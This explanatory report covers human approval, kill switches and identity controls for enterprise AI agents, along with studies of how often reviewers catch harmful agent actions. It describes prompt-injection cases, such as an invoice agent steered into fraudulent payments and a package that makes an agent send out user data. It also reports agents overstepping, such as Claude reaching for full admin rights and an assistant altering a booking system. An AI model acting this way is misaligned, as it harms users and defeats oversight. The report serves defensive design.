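# Human Approval and Kill Switches for AI Agents in Enterprise Identity Systems

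## How AI agents get access in a company, and where it can be cut off

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as sending an email, changing a record or starting a payment, and then carries them out in other software. Companies commonly give agents access through the same identity systems that sign in their staff. Those systems offer two controls over a running agent. Human approval holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. A kill switch stops the agent from acting, chiefly by disabling its identity and revoking its tokens, which are the credentials it presents to other applications. How well either control works depends on how the agent got its access and on which systems its request passes through before the action takes effect.

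### What an agent does

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping condition. A person or another system may set the task. The agent's software sends the model the instruction, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model's output selects a tool, and the software calls that tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process.

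So the model never accesses the tool directly. The draft also says the model must not see credentials, because an attacker who plants instructions in a document the model reads (a prompt injection) could otherwise make the model disclose them. The draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. One of the task force's working groups adopted it, and by September 2026 a successor document had replaced it.

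The example here is an invented company, with invented figures, that uses an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads supplier invoices, edits supplier records, including bank details, in the company's finance system, and starts payments through a payment service. This type of agent is familiar. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) follows an invoice-processing agent of the same kind from deployment to incident response. The coalition is an industry project with contributors from companies such as Google and IBM. Its list of failure scenarios also opens with an invoice agent, one that has broad write access to financial systems. Injected instructions steer that agent into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments, and the logs do not show who or what acted because the agent works under a shared technical account.

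### Identity providers and tokens

An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, authenticates people and software and issues the tokens they use. Authenticating a requester is separate from authorization, which determines what the requester may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating proof of a user's identity as permission for a tool action, because an agent can authenticate its user correctly and still go beyond the purpose for which the user delegated access.

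Most of this traffic runs on OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access without giving it anyone's password. The agent first authenticates to an authorization server, usually the identity provider. If its policy allows, the server returns an access token. The agent presents the token to an application, which validates it and decides what to permit. Microsoft says each access token in Entra has exactly one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the application that should accept it. The accounts-payable agent therefore needs separate tokens for the mailbox, the finance system and the payment service, and refusing one leaves the others usable.

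The application can verify a signed token by itself or check with the authorization server that the token is still active. The choice matters for shutdown, because an application that verifies tokens by itself isn't automatically notified when the issuer revokes one. Access tokens usually expire soon, but an agent that also holds a refresh token, which lasts longer, can get new ones without another sign-in. Microsoft's Conditional Access applies rules about who may get a token and at what level of risk. It evaluates them when Entra issues or refreshes a token, not each time the token is used, although some applications accept near-real-time notice of particular events.

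### Three ways for an agent to get in

Microsoft's documentation distinguishes three access patterns, and the accounts-payable agent could use all of them in one working day.

In delegated access, the agent uses a person's permissions on that person's behalf. For example, a clerk signs in to the agent and asks it to prepare the week's invoices. The audience of the sign-in token is the agent, not the finance system, so the agent exchanges that token for a new one that the finance system will accept. The new token identifies both the clerk, as its subject, and the agent.

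That second identifier separates delegation from impersonation, a distinction central to a paper by the OpenID Foundation (2025), the standards body behind the OpenID sign-in protocols. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user who granted authority and the agent using it. An impersonating agent works with the user's own credentials, so the application's logs record its calls as the user's. If the agent's calls to the payment service are indistinguishable from the clerk's, nobody can block the agent there without also locking out the clerk.

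The agent can use its own identity when no one has signed in. For example, it might check new invoices against purchase orders on a schedule overnight, using a token it requests with itself as the subject. To do this, it needs an agent identity, which is a directory record that lets the company recognise the agent, give it access, log it and disable it separately from any person. In Entra, according to Microsoft, the record has an identifier, a display name and optionally a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Credentials are kept in a separate "blueprint" rather than in the record. The blueprint is a template from which a company can create many agent identities of the same kind, and an administrator can disable all identities of that kind at once.

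Some systems accept only user accounts. If an agent needs a mailbox for suppliers and access to the finance team's chat channel, an administrator can create a user account for it and pair that account with the agent identity. The account then becomes the token's subject. Microsoft recommends this only where a system requires a user account. It recommends against giving an agent an ordinary staff account, because access policies built for people apply incorrectly to agents, risk detection degrades, and routine clean-ups of staff access can remove the agent's permissions by mistake. Microsoft also does not recommend the older "service principal", its standard account for conventional software, which has no enforced sponsor and no agent-specific audit entries.

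The access pattern determines which rules apply. A policy aimed at agent identities does not cover an agent's paired user account or delegated traffic, where the user is the subject. Microsoft has since documented the exclusion of delegated traffic, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to that documentation. An administrator who blocks only the accounts-payable agent's own identity may therefore stop only its overnight run.

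### One payment, four places to stop it

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,200, and the clerk asks the agent to pay whatever is due. The payment can then be stopped at four points.

1. **The agent's own software.** It gives the invoice to the model, and the model's output selects a tool call: pay €4,200 to this supplier. The software can hold or drop the call before anything leaves the agent.
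2. **Token issue.** The software requests a token for the payment service. The identity provider can refuse, for instance because an administrator has disabled the agent or because its risk level has risen.
3. **The agent gateway.** Many designs place a service between agents and the tools they call. The gateway receives the call together with its token and can check it, log it, block it or hold it for a person.
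4. **The receiving application.** The payment service validates the token, applies its own rules and either executes the payment or rejects it.

The agent's own software has the most context because it holds the invoice, the clerk's instruction and the model's output. But it is also the software being checked, and a bug or a successful attack can disable a check that runs inside it. This is one reason Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a confirmation click in the agent's interface alone as authorization.

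An identity provider can cut off access from outside the agent by refusing to issue a token, but this control is coarse. An access token typically works for many transactions, so an identity provider that issues one for the payment service usually has no information about the €4,200 payment and could not distinguish it from one for €42,000. An OAuth extension adds the details of a transaction to the token request, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests it for payment agents. Without something similar, refusal is all or nothing, and it takes effect only when the agent next needs a token.

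A gateway can inspect individual calls, including the amount and payee of a payment. The OpenID Foundation describes it as a policy enforcement point, a component that intercepts each request and applies the decision of a separate service, so the security team can change the rules without rewriting every application. Its weakness is that it controls only the calls routed through it. If the gateway itself breaks down, the coalition requires it to fail closed for highly capable agents, which means halting the agent or falling back to human approval.

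The receiving application is the last place to stop a request, and its rules apply whatever route the request took. The coalition's sample rule for a payment service allows the call if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70. The packaging supplier's invoice would pass, even if a forged email had led the agent to change that supplier's bank details the day before, because the rule checks the supplier's name and not the bank account. This is why the coalition wants checks at every hop as well as at the end. The change to the bank details was also a request, sent to the finance system, and there were points where it could have been stopped.

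### Approval, supervision and shutdown

Human approval, often called "human in the loop", can be required at any of these points, but it has to cover the specific action. The clerk who asked the agent to pay whatever was due did not approve a payment of €4,200 to a particular account. The OpenID Foundation notes that agents may act hours or days after the original instruction and may then need permission for things the first grant did not cover. Protocols exist that send these requests to the person's phone.

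Under supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person or a monitoring system watches and can step in. This differs most from an approval rule when nobody is paying attention, because a payment that would have waited for approval goes out. Supervision can cover far more actions because it does not hold each one up, but it may catch a payment only after the money has left.

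Supervision relies on runtime signals, information produced while an agent works that helps show whether it should keep its access. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the examples of a spike in payments to a new supplier and repeated attempts to exceed an amount limit. Security staff can respond without cutting off all access. They can narrow the agent's credentials, remove some of its delegated permissions, or move from supervision to approval by switching off automatic payments so that a person must approve each one.

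The kill switch is the most complete response, but in identity systems it blocks an agent from getting new tokens and leaves its program running. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling an agent identity prevents it from receiving tokens and authenticating, after which agents already running "might begin to fail". Okta describes its kill switch similarly, as a manual procedure that stops an agent from obtaining new tokens.

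Ending the program is a separate job for whoever controls the machine or platform it runs on. Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365*, for example, lists an action that blocks an agent's executable on managed Windows devices. Some vendors use "kill switch" to mean both revoking access and stopping the program. JumpCloud's *Kill-Switch Protocol vs. Legacy AI Revocation in AI Security* describes the identity service invalidating the tokens while the orchestration engine, the software that runs the agents, pauses the process.

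Fully stopping the accounts-payable agent requires disabling its identity, revoking its tokens and ending its process. If only the identity is disabled, the running agent can keep using any token that applications still accept, along with any access it has by other means. Killing the process doesn't revoke the tokens, so if an attacker has copied one, it may work from another machine until it expires. A scheduler may also restart the agent with its identity intact.

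### What the identity provider cannot reach

All of this assumes that the agent's access runs through the identity provider. Often it does not.

The simplest case is the static API key, a fixed string that an application issues and then accepts from anyone who presents it. Suppose a developer at the invented company connected the agent to the payment service with such a key during a trial, and nobody replaced it. The agent then never requests a token for payments, so blocking token issuance, one of the four stopping points, would not stop them. Microsoft says that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra's authentication entirely and that Conditional Access does not apply. An administrator could disable the agent in the directory and payments would still continue, because only the payment service can cancel the key.

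Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because the keys convey no identity, are not cryptographically tied to their rightful holder, tend to be long-lived and are awkward to replace. The Coalition for Secure AI tolerates narrowly scoped keys for simple, low-risk calls, preferably while they are being phased out. Under both positions, an agent that moves money should not have a static key.

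Static keys persist because OAuth was designed for human users. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break OAuth's assumptions because they act long after any human interaction and chain calls across several services in one task. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged end up replaying a user's token or handing out broad static keys, and they lose accountability in either case.

If an old application accepts only a key, a company can still keep that key away from the agent. The OpenID Foundation suggests a gateway that exchanges the agent's token for the key the application expects. *AI Identity* describes a vault that holds the credential and gives the agent only an opaque reference, which an administrator can invalidate. Either approach restores the company's ability to cut off the agent's access, provided no copy of the key remains in the agent's configuration.

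Unregistered agents are the other gap, because an administrator cannot disable a record that does not exist. An engineer may run an agent under a personal login. Some agents click through screens in a browser as a person would, and the OpenID Foundation considers their actions nearly impossible to tell from the user's. Other agents may be only half registered. Microsoft says earlier versions of its agent-building tools may have created agents as ordinary application accounts, which have a directory entry but no agent identity. According to EntraDiff, Microsoft began moving such agents from one of those tools, Copilot Studio, to agent identities in August 2026, with automatic migration from September.

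A less visible gap opens when an application grants an agent access directly. Aaron Parecki, Okta's director of identity standards and a co-author of the Kasselman draft, describes how this happens in an SC Media report. When an employee connects an agent to a business application and signs in through the identity provider, the administrator's log shows a routine sign-in. The application then issues its own token to the agent, but this step does not appear in the log. Parecki proposes Cross App Access, an OAuth extension that routes these connections through the identity provider, where policy can govern them. Okta has a commercial interest in the protocol, though any provider can implement it. Cross App Access has 25 companies among its early adopters and covers a small part of the software a large firm uses. Even with it, the application, not the identity provider, decides how long the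 token lasts.

The Coalition for Secure AI's adoption plan calls for companies to start by finding and registering every agent, then eliminate shared accounts and begin logging actions before refining the access rules.

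## What human approval catches and misses

Human approval protects a company only if reviewers refuse the requests they should refuse. Researchers usually measure this by the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer stops. They have measured it mainly on coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and in two experiments on office tasks such as email, purchasing and supplier invoices. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, so the conditions of each test matter at least as much as its result.

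### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and Claude Code is its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a command before running it, and the user allows or refuses it. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead.

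Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

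The classifier blocked all but 6 of the commands that testers blocked, plus 800 that a tester had approved. A company using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with the classifier alone, and 110 would still have got through.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many requests. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, since testers who reached 50 prompts could have been hastier from the start.

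### How far that result carries

With more than a thousand testers, chance could shift each figure by only about two percentage points either way, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% is real for these people and commands. It is less clear whether the gap holds for a company's own staff.

Anthropic published the figures when it announced that auto mode would be the default on several of its plans, so it was defending its own product change. The testers were also paid to work in a purpose-built environment, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer who could lose a production database.

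The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation on harder cases. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The second rate matters because a reviewer could catch every bad action by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

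The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so that a persuasive agent or a planted instruction cannot sway its decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A classifier could similarly misread the clerk's instruction to pay whatever is due.

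Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

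In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, because confirmation fatigue is real. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking helper program that sends out the user's data, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

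*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published two months later, supports the worry about helper programs. It tested six existing safeguards on tasks where the command looked routine but the code it started did the damage. Harm occurred in at least 35% of the tasks under every safeguard, including auto mode running on another company's models. The paper's own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an automated reviewer a report of what happened, reduced that to 7.8%. An automated reviewer that reads only a command's text can miss the same damage as a person who does, although it isn't subject to fatigue.

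Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice can be consistent with a human catch rate of 13.6%, because the experiment measured how people handle a stream of prompts while trying to finish other work, not what an engineer can do with one consequential change and time to examine it. The stream of prompts is also disappearing from Claude Code. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

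### Approval fatigue in daily work

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people approve individual prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users who reject a plan haven't necessarily spotted a danger either, since people also turn down plans that simply aren't what they had in mind. Still, the comparison shows that the same users will push back when a request describes work they have an opinion about.

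People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, which leaves no human approval to catch anything.

Practitioners describe the same drift. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something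 every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. But about 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

Field data on reviews of finished code suggest the same. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Written comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Reviewers might have learned that the agents were good, or the agents might have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to test these explanations. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also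 had the largest drop in comments. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

Asking a reviewer to approve everything can make a company less safe if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that safety is highest when only some requests go to the reviewer. This is a calculation with no human subjects, and the best number of requests depends on how fast the reviewer tires. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also simulates fatigue, adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

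### What the prompt shows

A rested and conscientious reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out the harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the user got an uninformative prompt, though a report can fall under both headings.

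Those prompts showed a command but not its effects. Some commands were long chains that few people could decipher. Others were short but just as opaque. A prompt to run a project's set-up script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Public reports over-represent disasters, so the 290 cases cannot be used to estimate how often users catch harmful actions. They do show how fatigue and poor information reinforce each other. People who learn that reading a prompt tells them little have less reason to read the next one, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

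The best evidence that human review can improve comes from an experiment on the content of prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a case similar to that of the accounts-payable agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows what went into the file and remembers the original restriction can tell that the request breaks it.

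Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompt designs:

- A short description of the action. Reviewers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests.
- The exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. They approved 43.3%.
- Those details with the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. They approved 32.5%.
- The same facts as in the log, arranged around a plain statement of what the action would do. They approved 24.2%.

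The catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%. Most of the gain came from giving reviewers the facts in any form. The further gain from replacing the log with a plain statement may have been luck, because it was within the margin of error. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the barest, and rated the task as much more demanding. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 103 of 120 compared with 110 with the barest prompt.

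For the packaging supplier's €4,200 invoice, the least detailed design would show the clerk only a familiar name and a plausible amount. The most detailed would also show that the agent changed the supplier's bank details the day before, based on an email, and that the money would go to the new account. Any clerk who has heard of invoice fraud would know to question the payment.

The quality of the plain statement depends on the quality of the monitoring behind it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions without human review. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs of one agent, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting the monitor decide the clear cases and sending people the ones where its evidence is incomplete.

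### Why rules written by users protected less

Letting people set rules in advance can also spare them the prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 overreached, and included attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

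Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

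The people who approved every action stopped about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% for those helped by the model and 40% for those who had written rules. The difference between approving every action and writing rules remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between having the model's help and writing rules did not.

The rules failed to protect mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask," which only postpones the decision until the agent acts. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved two-thirds of those. The group that reviewed every action individually let through 40% of the same actions. If the rule-writers had been as strict when prompted, their overall protection would have almost exactly matched that group's, so their answers to the prompts account for nearly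 all of the shortfall.

Yan's design cannot show why they clicked "allow" more often. Selection explains part of the difference, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left more permissive people answering. But selection cannot explain all of it, because the group as a whole still let more overreach through, even with automatic refusals counted. People who have set rules may treat whatever reaches them as already vetted, but the study did not test this.

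None of the required actions touched private data, so a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any required action. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", but participants could not have known in advance that private data would not be needed. The four broad categories also gave them no way to write a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one known recipient. The day was simulated, and no real money was at stake. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, which suggests that a company cannot judge its approval system by asking staff whether they feel in charge.

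Yan's result is evidence against rules that leave the decision to a person, but much weaker evidence against rules that make it automatically. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample payment rule, with its amount limit and approved-supplier list, is the second kind, and an administrator writes it once for everyone.

### The demands on the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that approving an agent's actions is hard mental work that current products do little to support. To judge a request well, a person has to know the task as an expert would, remember what the agent has done, follow where its plan is heading and foresee what could go wrong. That person usually also wants the job finished. An accounts-payable clerk, for example, is meant to clear the week's invoices and also check the agent that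 clears them, and every refusal delays the invoices.

People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and to settle on the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues add a longer-term problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A clerk who has not checked an invoice by hand for a year may no longer notice when something is odd. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but a laboratory study has since measured part of what it describes.

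In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily recognised faulty code when a failed check revealed the problem.

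Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect, which may partly reflect the time spent repairing it. A visible failure sharpened attention only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

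Human oversight still adds something under these strains. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites by clicking through screens, and found that people overseeing an agent helped it avoid manipulative page designs. But they also focused narrowly on the agent's chosen path, had a heavier mental load and became less aware of the manipulation around them.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose change the reviewer's job more than the approval screen. A company can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and have staff occasionally do the underlying task unaided to keep the skill. It can also assign approval to someone who gains nothing by approving. In the invented company, that would be one of the clerk's colleagues who has no invoices of her own to clear.

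### Measuring a company's own approvers

None of these experiments involved finance staff approving payments in their own company's systems. They also differ in how often a harmful request came up.

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common the harm was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 programmers | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% |
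| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences stated | 20 volunteers | 6 requests in 12 | 76% |

The lowest rate comes from the test in which harm was rarest. The tests differed too much in their tasks and participants to prove that rarity caused the low rate, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare. Violations are rare in an ordinary company, where an approver might see one bad payment in a month of good ones. In that respect, the approver is closer to Anthropic's testers than to the volunteers who scored 76%.

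A company cannot learn its own rate from its approval logs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the accounts-payable agent sends 1,000 payments a month for approval and that two are fraudulent. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing would approve 100%, so the two would look nearly the same in a monthly report.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists what a financial firm could collect instead: how long approvals take, how often reviewers refuse or edit a request, what the prompt displayed, and the quality of a sample of past decisions. It also proposes planting requests that contain a material error and blocking them before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves them. If approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

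The invented company could plant 20 such requests over a few months, including a payment to a supplier whose bank details had just changed. If the clerk stopped 15, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a margin of error from roughly 50% to 90%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to distinguish a working control from one that stops a seventh of the requests it should. Mitchell and colleagues also favour planted errors, and suggest that a miss should lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews.

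## Deciding which actions need a person

A company that knows roughly how often its reviewers catch harmful requests can work out which requests are worth their time. It can sort each action an agent might take into one of four groups: allowed, reviewed automatically, reviewed by a person, or forbidden. Government guidance largely agrees on what to consider when sorting, but it offers less help on when to involve a person. That depends on how much the company could lose, how likely the loss is, and how good the reviewer is.

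### Sorting the actions

The company first lists everything the agent's access permits, which is usually more than the company wants it to do. The accounts-payable agent needs permission to correct supplier records, for example, and that permission may also let it delete them. Some entries, such as "pay a supplier", are too broad and need splitting, because paying an account that appeared in the records yesterday carries a different risk from paying one the company has used for years.

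The sorting then runs in this order:

1. Forbid anything the agent has no reason to do, and anything that could cause a loss the company could not survive.
2. Allow actions that are easy to undo, cheap to get wrong and confined to the company, as long as they don't expose sensitive data or change permissions.
3. Send the rest to automated review, which may be a fixed rule such as an amount limit, a model that classifies requests, or both.
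4. Within that remainder, ask a person about the actions where human review is worth its cost, and about cases the automated reviewer cannot settle.
5. Refuse any action missing from the list until someone has sorted it.

The first step is to forbid some actions outright, because a prohibition doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to block an agent's access to a tool rather than instruct the agent not to use it. Coding tools offer similar controls. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions. Anyone who wants a forbidden action done has to run it personally or leave auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck,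 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid commands that delete a folder and everything inside it.

The allow group tends to grow too wide. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, nearly all of these users had in effect allowed any command, either outright or by permitting any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode ignores rules that broad. In finance, a similar rule might let the agent "update supplier records", which would cover both correcting a postcode and entering a new bank account.

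Automated review is easier to run well when most actions already fall into the simpler groups. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its classifier reviews only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing (running a command in an isolated environment) cover many of the others. Cursor also runs its test cases repeatedly. If the classifier allows the same request six times and blocks it four times, the usual cause is an unclear policy. A company could send such requests to a person until it has rewritten the policy.

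Refusing unlisted actions matches IMDA's advice to deny by default when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. IMDA recommends the same when the approvers are unreachable. For the accounts-payable agent, this default can make a payment late, but a late payment is usually easier to put right than a fraudulent one.

### What to look at in each action

People can easily misjudge whether an action is reversible. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule one, with an agent that emails people outside the company. The action's effect has to be reversible, and restoring a record doesn't always reverse the effect. A clerk can restore a supplier's old bank details in a minute, but a payment may already have gone to the new account.

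Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the last 10%, which include security and permission changes. Dayos puts password resets in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. The password can be reset again, but if an impostor requested the first reset, the second does not undo whatever that person read or sent in between.

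The size of the loss means the worst plausible outcome, including the work of repairing it and the effect of repeated actions. If the only limit is £5,000 per payment, a compromised agent could send a fraudster £4,000 every day for a month, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

Effects outside the company are harder to undo, and they reach people who never agreed to deal with an agent. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but he switches it off when the agent comments on a colleague's work and reads each comment before it goes out.

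Even reading can be risky when the data is sensitive. IMDA notes that the risk rises if the agent keeps memory between sessions, because it can then store what it read. The accounts-payable agent has to read suppliers' bank details to do its job. If it can also email outsiders, it could leak those details, so the company should judge the two permissions together.

Changes to permissions need the strictest treatment because they can undo the way other actions are sorted. An agent that can raise its own payment limit can move a payment into a less strict group. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied cyber agencies, would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Problems can arise even without an attacker. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data,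 and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account before a classifier blocked it. Deleting logs needs the same treatment because it removes the evidence that anyone would use to check the agent. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The last check is whether the action departs from what the user asked for. ASD (2026) describes a case that ABC News reported in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant did so, but in ways the user had not approved. It altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

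Nobody can list in advance which actions depart from the task, because that depends on what the user asked for. Publishing a report may be fine when a user has requested it, but at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish one on a public code-sharing site because an upload to an internal drive had failed. An automated reviewer therefore has to compare actions with the task while the agent works, and an action that is routine in one task may need a person's approval in another. IMDA includes such outliers among its triggers for human approval, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.

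Most of these considerations affect how much harm an error would do, but departure from the instruction mainly affects how likely an error is. IMDA lists other factors that mainly affect likelihood, such as the task's complexity, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to outside content. A company that can put even rough numbers on harm and likelihood can weigh them against the time and effort of asking a person.

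### When asking a person is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, *q* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of one review, including the delay. Without review, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* on each action. With review, the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but the company also pays *c*. Review therefore saves *p* × *L* × *q*, and asking a person is worthwhile when

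*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*

Suppose that a clerk at the invented company costs £30 an hour and spends two minutes on each review, so a review costs £1. The clerk's catch rate is 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured for coding commands. The other figures are invented.

If a £5,000 payment to a familiar supplier has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is £2.50. The clerk's review would save 13.6% of that, or £0.34, which is less than the review costs.

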